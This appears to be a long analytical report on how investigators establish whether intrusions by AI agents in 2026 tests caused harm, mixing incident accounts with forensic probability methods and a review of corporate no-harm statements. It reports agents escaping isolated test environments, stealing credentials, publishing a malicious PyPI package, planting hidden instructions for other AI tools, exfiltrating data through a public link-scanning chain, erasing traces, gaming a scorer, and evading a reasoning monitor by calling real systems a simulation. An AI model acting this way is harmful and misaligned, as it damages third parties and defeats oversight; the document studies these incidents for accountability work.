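The July agents also used systems that belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face. They launched the attack from a container that a customer rented from Modal, and they kept stolen credentials in a user's account on a storage platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1. To show that an intrusion harmed nobody, investigators also have to check for harm to these companies and their users, and no single party has all the records needed to do that.

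### Who holds the evidence

| Party | What it holds | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of the agents | Transcripts, records of outgoing traffic | What a request changed on the target, and what happened there later |
| Target | Server logs, files, backups | Who was behind the requests, and what else they did |
| Intermediary, such as a code host or web service | Account records, request logs, stored copies | Why the agent sent the data, and what the target did with it |

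Each organisation can confirm only what happened in the systems it controls. Modal confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way", according to OpenAI. But an agent had full control of a customer's container on that platform, and the customer is best placed to know what else was in it. OpenAI also found no evidence of effects on Organization 1 beyond the use of one user's account. According to the same report, an agent used exposed credentials to add an image tag, a name that points to a particular container image, to an existing repository there. The platform might regard this as ordinary account activity, but the repository's owner would want to know which image the tag pointed to and who had downloaded it.

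Intermediaries can also hold the only evidence about the operator's own users. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that agents posted 53 user-provided images to image-hosting sites at unlisted links. The hosts' access logs could show whether anyone opened the images. OpenAI declined to say when the agents posted them, so outsiders can't tell how long they were exposed (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*).

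### A joint procedure

The operator usually has to start, because many targets don't know that anything happened. A joint investigation could take six steps:

1. Search the transcripts and outgoing network records for every outside address, account, credential and upload.
2. Ask each possible target and intermediary to save its logs immediately, before the analysis is finished.
3. Send each target a list of the agent's actions, with exact times, source addresses and requests.
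4. Exchange identifiers, such as account names, hostnames and hashes of stolen keys. Matching hashes show that both sides have the same key without either one sending it.
5. Match each action in the transcripts with an entry in the target's log, and investigate whatever is left over on either side.
6. Record every target's answer, and which targets never answered.

Suppose a transcript contains 40 requests to a server in one hour, and the server's log has 46 from the same source. The extra six could be automatic retries, the work of another agent, or part of a run that the transcript doesn't cover. If the log has only 37, the missing three may have failed before reaching the server or arrived from a different address.

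Saving the logs early matters because reviewing old transcripts can take months. OpenAI is working backward month by month from the Hugging Face intrusion. If each month of activity took a month to review, investigators would reach July's activity in August, about a month after it happened, but wouldn't reach May's until October, about five months after. Many targets would have deleted their logs by then. The operator could send the requests in step 2 much sooner if it first did a quick pass that only listed outside addresses.

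### The match on 20 July 2026

Until 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face did not know they were investigating the same agents. Nothing in OpenAI's 19 July alert pointed to Hugging Face.

OpenAI's security staff analysed a file that the agents had left on Organization 1's platform and used it to find the account where the agents stored data. The account held stolen credentials, which OpenAI then reported to Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

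A shared credential doesn't prove that two companies are dealing with the same intruder, because several intruders can find a key posted in public. OpenAI writes only that the match made a common incident "possible". Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. These findings made the case for a common incident much stronger, since an unrelated intruder would have had little reason to use the address of OpenAI's internal software store. The victim may not know what such a hostname refers to until its owner recognises it.

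OpenAI would have had reason to make this contact even if Hugging Face had never disclosed the intrusion, because the credentials showed whose they were. Notifying the issuer of every stolen key is therefore a good way to find victims who haven't gone public. This won't reveal targets whose keys the agents never took or stored.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The operator in a case later that month was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI allowed the models internet access and ran them with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. On 28 July its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and reviewed all 122 using automated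 scans and expert reading.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in one of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public project on GitHub and invented people to vouch for it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Mythos 5 also mistook two real developers for targets in the exercise.

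AISI has not identified any resulting real-world harm. The evidence that the malicious code did no harm is good, because a maintainer refused it and GitHub helped remove what the agent had left behind. The evidence is weaker for the harmful files that the agent sent to people through an online transfer service, because only a recipient's machine would record what happened after someone opened one. AISI contacted the other affected parties but does not report how many checked their machines.

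The agent also planted hidden instructions where it expected other AI coding tools to read them. AISI can't notify the owners of those tools unless it learns who they are, perhaps from GitHub's access logs. Another agent left account details in public so that agents in later runs could use them, and some did. Until somebody closed those accounts, an agent run by a different organisation could also have used them.

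AISI then began auditing its earlier tests. iTnews reports that it had scanned about 40,000 older transcripts containing nearly four million messages. The article doesn't include the results, so the scan is not yet evidence that the earlier tests were clean.

### Anthropic's search and the PyPI package

Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed its model Claude could have reached the internet. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents. It had used an AI agent for the search to save time, and the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while collecting material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

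Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking tests. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four again is a useful check, although the people who designed the search already knew what those incidents looked like.

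In one of the four cases, Mythos 5 uploaded three versions of a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security vendor's database.

Anthropic says it has notified all affected parties. In its summary of the case, it doesn't say what the other 14 systems were, what the package took from them or whether their owners investigated. Security companies often install new packages automatically to test them, so some of the 15 may have been test machines with nothing valuable on them. Others could have been developers' laptops with working keys. Each owner would need to look for the package, list the keys it could have read and check where it sent data.

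The count of 15 may also be too low, depending on how Anthropic obtained it. If Anthropic counted systems that reported back to the agent, it would have missed any machine that installed the package but blocked the outgoing connection. PyPI's download logs could reveal such machines, although a company's internal mirror might have downloaded the package once and passed it to many machines.

### The Medicare portal in Australia

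The Australian case shows how late a target can learn of an intrusion. An OpenAI agent working on a task about medical spending broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public data portal run by the government agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from documents tabled in parliament. *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a news site about AI agents, collects further dates from press reports.

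| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after searching old runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public Services Australia inbox |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and notify the Australian Signals Directorate |
| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details |

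The delay could have determined whether any server logs from the break-in survived. A server that kept logs for 60 days would still have had the 18 June entries on 12 August, but by 10 September its oldest entries would have dated from 12 July. The break-in took place between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June Canberra time, so anyone who searched only the 18 June entries in logs kept in local time would have missed it.

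OpenAI said in its email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed personal information or credentials, deleted data or established ongoing access. The transcripts are good evidence of what the agent read, but they can't show whether anyone else used the flaw. The flaw could be used without a password and was still there in September, so Services Australia would need its own logs to rule out other intruders.

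By 15 September the agency's staff and penetration testers had confirmed that the flaw existed, which made OpenAI's account plausible but didn't establish what the agent had done in June. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) reports that the agent gained access to public and non-public files. The AI Incident Database's *government of australia* page adds that officials said the agent had written files to an internal server and that they knew of no access to personal Medicare information. OpenAI's email mentioned one file. An inventory of the server could show whether the agent had written others and whether the server held any patient records.

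OpenAI apologised on 28 September, and its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that its models accessed Australian government websites in unauthorised ways. The next day it found another case. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) relays the *Guardian*'s report that agents had accessed historical, non-public bushfire data on a New South Wales government site in June. OpenAI notified the state after a 48-hour review, compared with at least 29 days for the Medicare portal.

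TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reported on 2 October that the confirmed unauthorised access in Australia was limited to the Medicare portal. OpenAI disclosed the New South Wales case that evening. The earlier statement covered only what the review had found so far, but readers could easily have taken it for a final count.

### What outsiders found in 48 hours

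*Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) covers the same agents without using transcripts or server logs. The team, from the security company Asymmetric Security, spent 48 hours searching public traces of activity between March and September. They found probes of sites including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic.

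The agents got around their restricted internet access by combining two public services. An agent put a small program inside a link to httpbin, which returned the program as a web page. The agent then asked urlquery, which scans suspicious links, to open the page in a browser. The program fetched data from the target and wrote it into the page's title, and urlquery published the title in a report that the agent could read.

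This chain leaves the evidence in three separate records. The target's log would show a visit from urlquery's browser, which opens links for many people, but nothing connecting the visit to OpenAI. The retrieved data is in urlquery's report, and the reason for the request is in OpenAI's transcript.

Public traces gave better evidence of attempts than of their results. Agents had added the condition "1=1" to requests sent to a US Department of Education database. This condition is always true and can make a badly protected database return every row. Majid and colleagues confirmed the attempt but not that it worked. They did find that requests to a test version of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's site had returned data, all of it public as far as they knew.

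They couldn't rule out access to sensitive data, because the records left by some of the agents' methods were erased or inaccessible. Cleaning up can also remove evidence. Majid and colleagues reproduce a request for help with the Australian health data that an agent posted on a public wiki. An administrator later deleted the request, but someone had saved a copy.

### What a transcript search can miss

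A search for the names of known targets would miss many requests sent through urlquery, because the target's address can be encoded inside a longer link, so investigators have to decode the links first. They also need to search the right transcripts, as Anthropic discovered in August, and some activity may have no transcript.

The model's own explanations can mislead a reviewer. Anthropic tested new monitors on its incidents. These monitors read a model's reasoning, and they would have missed the PyPI case because Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them the individual tool outputs without the earlier context. A second review that leaves out the reasoning could therefore catch cases that a review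 of the reasoning misses.

Transcripts also can't show whether a target meant its data to be public. TechSpot reports that OpenAI notifies organisations when it can't tell, so a notice doesn't always mean agents broke in. OpenAI's review covers about 50 petabytes of records. AI systems filter possible cases before people examine them, so people may never see a case that the filter rejects.

### When no target reports harm

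An operator that says it isn't aware of any harm may mean that targets checked and found none, or only that nobody complained. The cases above suggest that a lack of complaints is weak evidence that no harm occurred. Services Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion 84 days later, from OpenAI's email. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records, which Anthropic discovered by scanning its own transcripts.

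By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, a figure that Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) also gives. That is a count of notices sent. To show how much the targets' answers add, an operator would have to publish something like this invented breakdown:

| Response | Targets | Evidence about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Checked complete logs and found no harm | 30 | Good, for these 30 |
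| Checked, but the logs from that date were gone | 20 | Little |
| Replied without checking | 10 | None |
| Never answered | 40 | None |

None of these 100 targets has reported harm, but only 30 have checked records that could have revealed it.

The operator can get more useful answers by asking questions that a target can settle from its records. An organisation that hasn't looked can truthfully answer no to "Have you noticed any problems?" The operator would learn more by asking whether the server's logs cover 18:00 to 19:00 UTC on 18 June, whether they contain the 40 requests on an attached list, and what the server sent back.

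## How much an empty search proves

A target that checks complete logs and finds nothing has good evidence that no harm occurred, but the remaining risk could be 1% or 25%. Investigators can calculate that risk if they can estimate how likely the intruder was to leave something behind and how likely the search was to find it.

### The chance that something remains

In the earlier example, a company with 100 servers suspected that an intruder had created an extra administrator account. Suppose intruders do this in 300 of every 1,000 similar intrusions. As before, the search covers 80% of the servers and recognises 90% of such accounts on those servers, so it finds 216 of the 300 and misses 84. It also finds nothing in the 700 intrusions without such an account. That makes 784 empty searches, and in 84 of them, about 11%, the intruder still has an account.

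Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the intruder left something. Let *d* be the probability that the search finds it if it is there, which is coverage times sensitivity. After an empty search, the probability that something remains is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

The top line is the probability that the intruder left something and the search missed it. The bottom line adds the probability that there was nothing to find. With *p* = 0.3, the results are:

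| Search | *d* | Chance that something remains |
|---|---|---|
| Can't recognise what the intruder left | 0 | 30% |
| Looks for a technique the tools barely detect | 0.2 | 26% |
| Covers 80% of servers, recognises 90% of accounts | 0.72 | 11% |
| Covers 80% of servers, recognises every account | 0.8 | 8% |
| Covers 95% of servers, recognises every account | 0.95 | 2% |

The first row applies no matter how many servers the company searches. *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011) applies the same formula to a search for alien probes. If a region has a 50% chance of being empty beforehand, surveying half of it and finding no probe raises that chance to 67%. If the images are too coarse to show a probe, the chance stays at 50% even after a survey of the whole region.

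Multiplying coverage by sensitivity is valid only if the account is equally likely to be on any server, but an intruder may prefer servers that keep no logs. If any account the intruder left has a 50% chance of being on one of the 20 unexamined servers, *d* falls to 0.45 and the remaining risk rises to 19%.

The formula also applies only to an empty search. Epidemiologists use a similar calculation to estimate the chance that a country is free of a disease. *Combining information from surveys of several species*, which covers a parasite in the Nordic countries, states that every result must be negative after follow-up tests have ruled out false alarms. An investigation with three unexplained files doesn't meet that condition.

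A search that finds something needs a different calculation. The July agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where the company's responders removed 22 administrator accounts on 20 July. If their search had a 95% chance of finding each account, it probably missed about one. With a 72% chance, it probably missed eight or nine. The responders were also rebuilding OpenAI's compromised cluster, so they didn't have to rely on the search alone.

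### When a second search helps

Suppose the first search has *d* = 0.8 and leaves an 8% risk. If a second search with the same *d* also finds nothing, and the reasons it might miss something are unrelated to the first search's, the risk falls to 1.7%, because the 8% becomes the new *p*. If the second search has exactly the same blind spots, it misses whatever the first one missed, and the risk stays at 8%.

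Most pairs of searches fall somewhere between these cases. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) had to estimate where. The airliner crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with two flight recorders, each with an underwater sound beacon. Ships listened for a month and heard nothing. Stone and colleagues estimated that a beacon had an 80% chance of surviving the crash, and that a ship passing within range had a 90% chance of detecting a working one. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 92% chance of detecting at least one. If the crash would destroy both or neither, the chance was 72%. They thought the second case more likely and settled on 77%.

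In April 2011 another search found the wreck in an area that the listening ships had thoroughly covered. Investigators recovered one beacon, connected it to a charged battery and got no signal. Both beacons had apparently failed, so listening again with the same equipment would not have found the wreck.

If two security tools read the same log, an intruder who switches it off deprives both of that data. Buying the tools from different companies helps only partly. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) cites earlier studies in which programmers working separately tended to make the same mistakes. It finds that treating the flaws in different versions of a program as independent can overstate how much work an attacker has to do.

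A second search is more useful if it draws on different evidence. Swarm traces used public records of the July intrusion and reported many agent behaviours not publicly known before, including attempts to remove traces of the agents' work. A successful attempt could hide the same action from both searches, so they may not be independent.

Investigators can allow for a failure that they haven't identified. After the Air France crash, aircraft searched the ocean surface for almost six days before anyone found debris. Stone and colleagues thought a working search was so unlikely to take that long that they assigned a 70% probability to the search having been ineffective for unknown reasons. Suppose investigators of an intrusion assign a 10% probability to a failure that would make all their searches ineffective, such as the intruder's tampering with their tools. If *p* = 0.3 and each working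 search has *d* = 0.8, one empty search leaves a risk of 11%, two leave 5.5%, and no number of further searches can bring it below 4%.

A perfectly clean result can be a sign that the search failed. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that once a systemic failure is possible, further agreement can reduce confidence in a conclusion. Suppose a working detection tool raises about five false alarms on average on a network of this size, and a broken one raises none. A working tool would have less than a 1% chance of raising no alarms. If investigators initially put the chance that the tool was broken at 10%, the absence of alarms should raise it to about 96%. The chance that something remains would then be 29%, almost the same as before the search. If the tool had instead raised a few alarms and investigators had found them all to be false, that chance would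 be 8%.

The sonar teams looking for the airliner had a similar check. They detected oil drums and other small objects on the seabed, which showed that the sonar was working.

### Checking a sample of machines

Some companies have too many machines for investigators to examine them all. Suppose an intruder has compromised 5 of 1,000 machines and investigators examine 200 at random. Each compromised machine has an 80% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance of missing all five is about 0.8⁵, or 33%. This assumes that investigators always recognise a compromised machine when they examine it. If they recognise only 90%, the chance rises to 37%.

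If an intruder had compromised five machines in a network of 1,000, investigators would have to examine about 450, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the five. If the intruder had compromised only one, they would have to examine 950.

Animal-health authorities face the same problem when they declare a country free of a disease. *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*, which concerns the sheep disease scrapie, states that absolute proof is impossible. Confidence depends on the number of animals tested, the accuracy of the test and the "design prevalence", the share of animals that testers assume would be infected if the disease were present. A design prevalence is harder to justify for an intrusion, because a contagious disease tends to spread, while an intruder may need only one machine to get back in.

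Examining the riskiest machines first can help a great deal. *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling* describes how Swiss researchers kept their sample small by choosing as many farms as possible from high-risk groups. Suppose that, in the example, 100 machines lie on the intruder's likely route and each compromised machine has an 80% chance of being among them. Investigators who examine all 100, plus 100 of the others at random, have less than a 0.1% chance of missing all five compromised machines.

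But if the intruder took an unexpected route and all five are among the other 900, the same plan misses them 55% of the time, which is worse than choosing all 200 at random. When the route is uncertain, investigators should choose a substantial share of the sample at random.

Confidence also declines after the search, because somebody could break in again. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* describes how epidemiologists include the chance of reintroduction in their estimates. Suppose a search leaves an 8% chance that an intruder still has access, and each later week adds a 1% chance of a new intrusion. If the company stops looking, the chance that an intruder has access after ten weeks is about 17%.

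### Being right about all four claims

A no-harm statement claims that the intruder stole nothing, altered nothing, left no implants and kept no access. If investigators are 95% sure of each claim and errors in the claims are independent, the probability that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. To be 95% sure of the whole statement, they would need to be almost 99% sure of each claim.

When four claims are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true depends on how their errors are related. It is 95% if the claims all depend on the same log and would be false together, but 80% if no two could be false at once. Investigators who don't know how the errors are related can therefore guarantee only 80%.

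The more organisations report no harm, the more likely it is that at least one of them is wrong. If 30 organisations each report no harm with 95% confidence and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all 30 are right is only 21%.

### Measuring *d* with planted traces

Investigators can estimate *d* by planting harmless traces, much as researchers install implants to test a tool. *Proof of a Negative?* (Nute, 2005) describes a class exercise based on the same principle. Students search an outdoor plot for small items, such as cartridge cases. They try several techniques, record how often each succeeds, and consider how much a second technique would add. Nute compares the result to the limit of detection in a drug test, which depends on the substance, what it is mixed with, and the method.

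Security researchers mostly measure individual tools. According to *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016), the usual detection metrics mainly serve to assess one system or compare two. But a statement that an intrusion did no harm depends on the whole investigation, including any missing logs and unopened alerts.

A test of the whole investigation could work like this:

1. Someone outside the search team creates harmless traces, such as an unused account, a scheduled task that only writes the date, or a script that contacts the company's own server.
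2. They place the traces on randomly chosen systems, including systems with poor logs, and keep a sealed list. They use copies or similar machines where planting a trace would alter evidence.
3. The search team does its normal work without knowing how many traces there are or where.
4. Both teams compare the findings with the list and remove every planted trace.

Choosing systems at random matters because testing only well-monitored servers would measure sensitivity but not coverage.

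If the search team finds all 30 of 30 planted traces, its search could still miss up to about 10% of traces. This estimate uses a rule that *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gave surgeons. If a complication hasn't occurred in *n* operations, its true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A search that misses 10% of traces would find all 30 about 4% of the time. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the team would need to find about 300 out of 300.

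The 10% is an upper limit, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such cautious limits as best estimates in later calculations can lead to bad decisions. Suppose one tool finds 30 of 30 traces and another finds 285 of 300. The upper limits for their miss rates are about 10% and 8%, so the second tool looks better. The best estimates reverse that ranking. The second tool's is 5%, while the first tool's is about 3% under a standard calculation that starts by treating all miss rates as equally likely. A different "neutral" starting assumption gives 1.6% for the first tool. Since the estimate depends on the starting assumption, the paper recommends basing that assumption on what is known about the tool.

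A detection rate measured with planted traces applies only to similar traces, which is the main difficulty with new attack paths. If testers plant 30 accounts and scheduled tasks, they learn little about whether the search would find a forged token or an implant that exists only in memory. Suppose intruders who leave something use familiar and new methods equally often, and the search finds 95% of familiar traces but only 20% of new ones. If the prior probability that the intruder left something is *p* = 0.3, an empty search still leaves a 15% chance that something remains undetected, and new methods account for 94% of that risk. Planting more familiar traces would make the 95% figure more precise without reducing the risk.

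Planting more kinds of trace would help more than planting more copies of each. If the 30 traces are three copies each of ten kinds, and the search either always finds a kind or always misses it, the test has only ten independent results. If the search finds all ten, the testers can be 95% confident only that it misses no more than 26% of kinds. Even that figure assumes the ten kinds are a fair sample of those an intruder might leave.

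Testers can make the sample fairer by including methods that the search team has never seen. They could copy these from transcripts of earlier intrusions or ask an AI model to invent new ones. The team shouldn't adjust its tools to the traces these methods leave before the test, because the test would then measure how well the tools find familiar traces.

### The argument over absence of evidence

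Digital investigators often have to comment on whether something never happened. Forensic Focus' *It's not always what you find…* gives the example of checking whether a laptop was ever used to visit a particular website. A common response to an empty result is that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence".

Finding nothing is strong evidence of absence when a search would very probably have found something that was there, and weak evidence when it wouldn't. Brewer describes this as the usual modern view in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, and traces the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" to an 1895 argument about glaciers, in which one geologist credited it to another, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself argued from absence in a way the modern view supports. He rejected a theory that the sea had once covered part of the land,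 because the sea would have left traces all over the country and almost none existed.

Forensic scientists have reached the same position. Thompson and Scurich (2018), in *When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of absence?*, warn that the slogan can mislead when someone has actually looked for a trace. Taroni, Bozza and colleagues (2019), in *More on the question ‘When does absence of evidence constitute evidence of*, separate looking and finding nothing from having no information because nobody looked or reported a result. They measure an empty result by its likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two explanations. For an intrusion this is

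probability of an empty search if something remains / probability of an empty search if nothing remains = (1 − *d*) / 1

With *d* = 0.8 the ratio is 0.2, so an empty search divides the odds that something remains by five. With *p* = 0.3, the odds fall from 3 to 7 to 0.6 to 7, which is the same 8% probability as before.

The ratio can also be 1, which means the result supports neither hypothesis. Taroni and colleagues give the example of a suspect who changed his T-shirt immediately after an alleged attack. Finding none of the victim's DNA on the new shirt is not evidence either way. A clean container is equally uninformative if the platform created it after the intruder left.

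The obvious objection is that *p* and *d* are guesses. *Objective Evidence and Absence* (Strevens 2008) develops this objection using the search for fossils of an intermediate species. Finding a fossil proves that the species existed. The chance of missing the fossils of a species that did exist depends on how it lived, how its remains were preserved and where people dug, and scientists disagree about all of these. They can agree that an empty search is evidence against the species, but not on how strong that evidence is, so they can't tell whether the species probably never existed or they haven't looked hard enough.

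A company with an empty search for implants is in much the same position. One reply is to calculate the result for a range of values:

| Chance beforehand that something was left | After a search with *d* = 0.2 | With *d* = 0.8 | With *d* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 26% | 8% | 2% |
| 60% | 55% | 23% | 7% |

If investigators agree that *d* is at least 0.95, the remaining risk is at most 7%, even in the most pessimistic row. If they can't agree whether *d* is 0.2 or 0.95, the risk could be anywhere from under 1% to 55%, so they need a better search. Stone and colleagues also worked from more than one assumption. They doubted that the beacons had worked, so they made a second map of likely crash locations that assumed both had failed, and the wreck lay in one of its high-probability areas.

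Another reply is to report the likelihood ratio and let readers supply their own *p*. The practitioner then doesn't have to guess *p*, but still has to guess *d*. Morrison and Enzinger, in *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?*, argue that practitioners should estimate the ratio from data and report its precision. Planted traces can provide that data for familiar methods, which answers much of Strevens's objection in those cases. For new methods, there may be no relevant data.

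In *Digital evidence, 'absence' of data and ambiguous patterns of reasoning*, Biedermann and Vuille (2016) discuss a Swiss court case about a man suspected of throwing a hand grenade at his estranged wife. Police detected no signal from his mobile devices at the scene, and the court remarked that he could still have been there. Biedermann and Vuille object that the court considered only the prosecution's explanation. They accept judgement where data is lacking, because each case is unique. With their illustrative figures, the missing signal is about ten times more probable if he was not the attacker than if he was. If an attacker would probably have left his phone at home, that ratio moves towards 1. An empty search is likewise weaker evidence that an intrusion left nothing behind if the intruder hides its traces.

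They argue that investigators don't always need exact figures, since it can be enough to establish which explanation makes the result more probable. That doesn't fully answer Strevens, who already accepts that people can agree on which explanation the evidence favors. A company deciding whether to rebuild 200 servers also needs at least a rough idea of how strongly the evidence favors it.

Their other suggestion is more useful for a new attack path. Before the search, investigators write down what they expect to see if the intruder left something and what they expect if it didn't. They might write, for example, that if the intruder used the stolen key on the backup storage, the provider's log will contain a request with that key's identifier. After the search, others can check whether the log covers the right dates, whether the intruder could have altered it, and whether the service records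 such requests. Brewer similarly argues that absences deserve attention even when traces are unlikely to survive, because each one directs researchers to assumptions they can test. If the provider doesn't record reads, the empty search didn't test the claim about the backup, and investigators can look for billing records that might.

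## What a no-harm statement can say

Customers and regulators usually see only a few sentences from the company, often published within days of the break-in. They rarely see the logs or the estimate of what a search could have missed, and the company's statement can mislead them even if every sentence in it is true.

### Statements that companies later revised

In August 2022 LastPass, which stores customers' passwords, announced that an intruder had copied source code from its development system. The company said it had seen "no evidence that this incident involved any access to customer data". In September it repeated this, declared its investigation complete and said the intruder had been active for four days in August. In December it disclosed that an intruder had copied backups of customers' password vaults. The intruder had used information from the first break-in to attack LastPass's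 cloud storage, and stayed active there until 26 October. The September statement was accurate about the development system, but LastPass published it while the intruder was active in the cloud storage.

Okta, which runs sign-in systems for other companies, reported on 3 November 2023 that an intruder in its customer support system had accessed files belonging to 134 customers, fewer than 1% of the total. By the end of the month it had learned that the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of nearly everyone who used that system. Okta had missed this because its staff reran the intruder's report with a filter that the intruder hadn't applied. They found the mistake when they noticed that the file recorded in the log was larger than the one they had produced.

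In July 2023, Microsoft disclosed that a Chinese group had used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at about 25 organisations. In September it explained that the key had probably leaked into a crash report (a saved copy of a failed program's memory), which the group then took using an engineer's account. Microsoft no longer had logs from that time and called this "the most probable mechanism". It never found a crash report that contained the key. A US government review board found that Microsoft had admitted to the board in November 2023 that its explanation was inaccurate, but didn't correct it publicly until March 2024, after repeated questions.

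The companies in the July 2026 case also published early accounts that later evidence changed. OpenAI (2026) issued its first statement on 21 July and added dated updates below the headline.

| Subject | Earlier wording | Later finding | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of intruders | Hugging Face's timeline, 27 July: "an autonomous AI agent" | METR, 26 August: about 700 agents | METR had the transcripts |
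| The agents' aim | OpenAI, 21 July: "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test | METR: mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked | METR read the agents' reasoning, which showed that they could already produce the answers |
| Other services | OpenAI, 28 July: four accounts on four services, plus "a few" in other tests | Notices to more than 100 organisations by 26 September | OpenAI reviewed more of its agents' activity |

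The entries in the last row aren't directly comparable, because a notice doesn't always mean that agents broke in. They still show how little a reader could have inferred in July about the eventual size of the problem.

Hugging Face made smaller corrections to its timeline. Dubach reports that it distinguished the whole campaign, which lasted about four and a half days, from the two and a half days that agents spent inside its own systems. The duration determines which logs investigators need. On 30 July Hugging Face also clarified that the creators of the ExploitGym test had no part in OpenAI's test run, and that an unknown third party had set up the service the agents used as a launchpad. Dubach argues that these corrections aren't a failure of public reporting, but that changing the claims silently would have been. Microsoft's case supports this, because readers relied on its explanation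 for months after the company knew it was wrong.

However, a correction doesn't reach every copy. noze's summary of the original timeline gives "no" as the settled answer to whether the intrusion affected customer or partner data, even though Hugging Face had already confirmed that agents accessed five customer datasets.

This section includes these cases because the accounts changed, so they can't show how often that happens. There doesn't seem to be a published study of how many "no evidence" statements later prove wrong. A study that counted corrections would tend to undercount errors, because a company corrects an error only if someone discovers it. Amended filings with the US securities regulator would be easier to count, but many only add costs or dates.

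### Five wordings, from weakest to strongest

Companies use a few phrases to report that they found no harm. The table ranks five of them by how much evidence a company needs to use each one honestly.

| Wording | What the company needs | How it can still be wrong or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| "We are not aware of any theft" | Answers from the people who would know | Nobody looked |
| "We found no evidence of theft" | A search of some kind | The search was poor, or the records never existed |
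| "We examined these records and found no theft" | A list of the systems, dates and records, including the gaps | The method misses some kinds of theft |
| "We verified that these files are unchanged" | A complete comparison with a sound reference | The intruder altered the reference, or changed a file and then restored it |
| "The intruder could not have taken this data" | Proof that every route stayed closed throughout the intrusion | The intruder used an unknown route |

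Changing the second wording to the third helps readers the most and takes the least work, since investigators may only need to list what they examined. LastPass's September statement would have been much less reassuring if it had said that the search covered the development system but not the cloud storage that held customers' backups.

A no-harm statement may also cover only activity above a certain severity or scale. On 28 July OpenAI wrote that it had "not identified any other activity at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face intrusion. The same update described agents using exposed credentials to enter accounts on other services. Those cases didn't contradict the statement, because OpenAI considered them less severe. OpenAI added that it had "not seen evidence of broader impact" on those services, but the services held most of the records that could have shown such impact.

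A flat denial can be harder to classify. OpenAI's technical report states that the activity "had no impact on OpenAI's customer data". That sounds as strong as the last two wordings, so it needs similar support. OpenAI would have to show either that none of the 956 secrets that agents read from its cloud account gave access to customer data, or that complete logs show no one used them for that purpose.

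The denial also covers only "this activity". It may not cover the 53 user images that OpenAI's agents posted on public hosting sites, though a customer who remembers only "no impact on customer data" could assume it does.

"We believe" has no fixed place in the ranking, because the belief could rest on complete access logs or on a guess about what the attackers wanted. On 31 August, METR described two security incidents of its own, in which attackers stole a key for public AI models and later probed its public systems. It wrote that it believed "no sensitive information was accessed in either incident". Readers have to look at the accompanying description of the incidents to see what that belief rests on.

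"Could not have" is the strongest wording but the easiest to get badly wrong, because it depends on knowing every route. OpenAI's 21 July statement describes its tests as running in a "highly isolated environment" where agents could only install software packages. The agents got out through the system that supplied those packages, so anyone who had relied on that design before July to write that they couldn't reach Hugging Face would have been wrong. A search with a measured detection rate would often deserve more trust than a proof that assumes there are no unknown flaws.

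### Scales for expressing certainty

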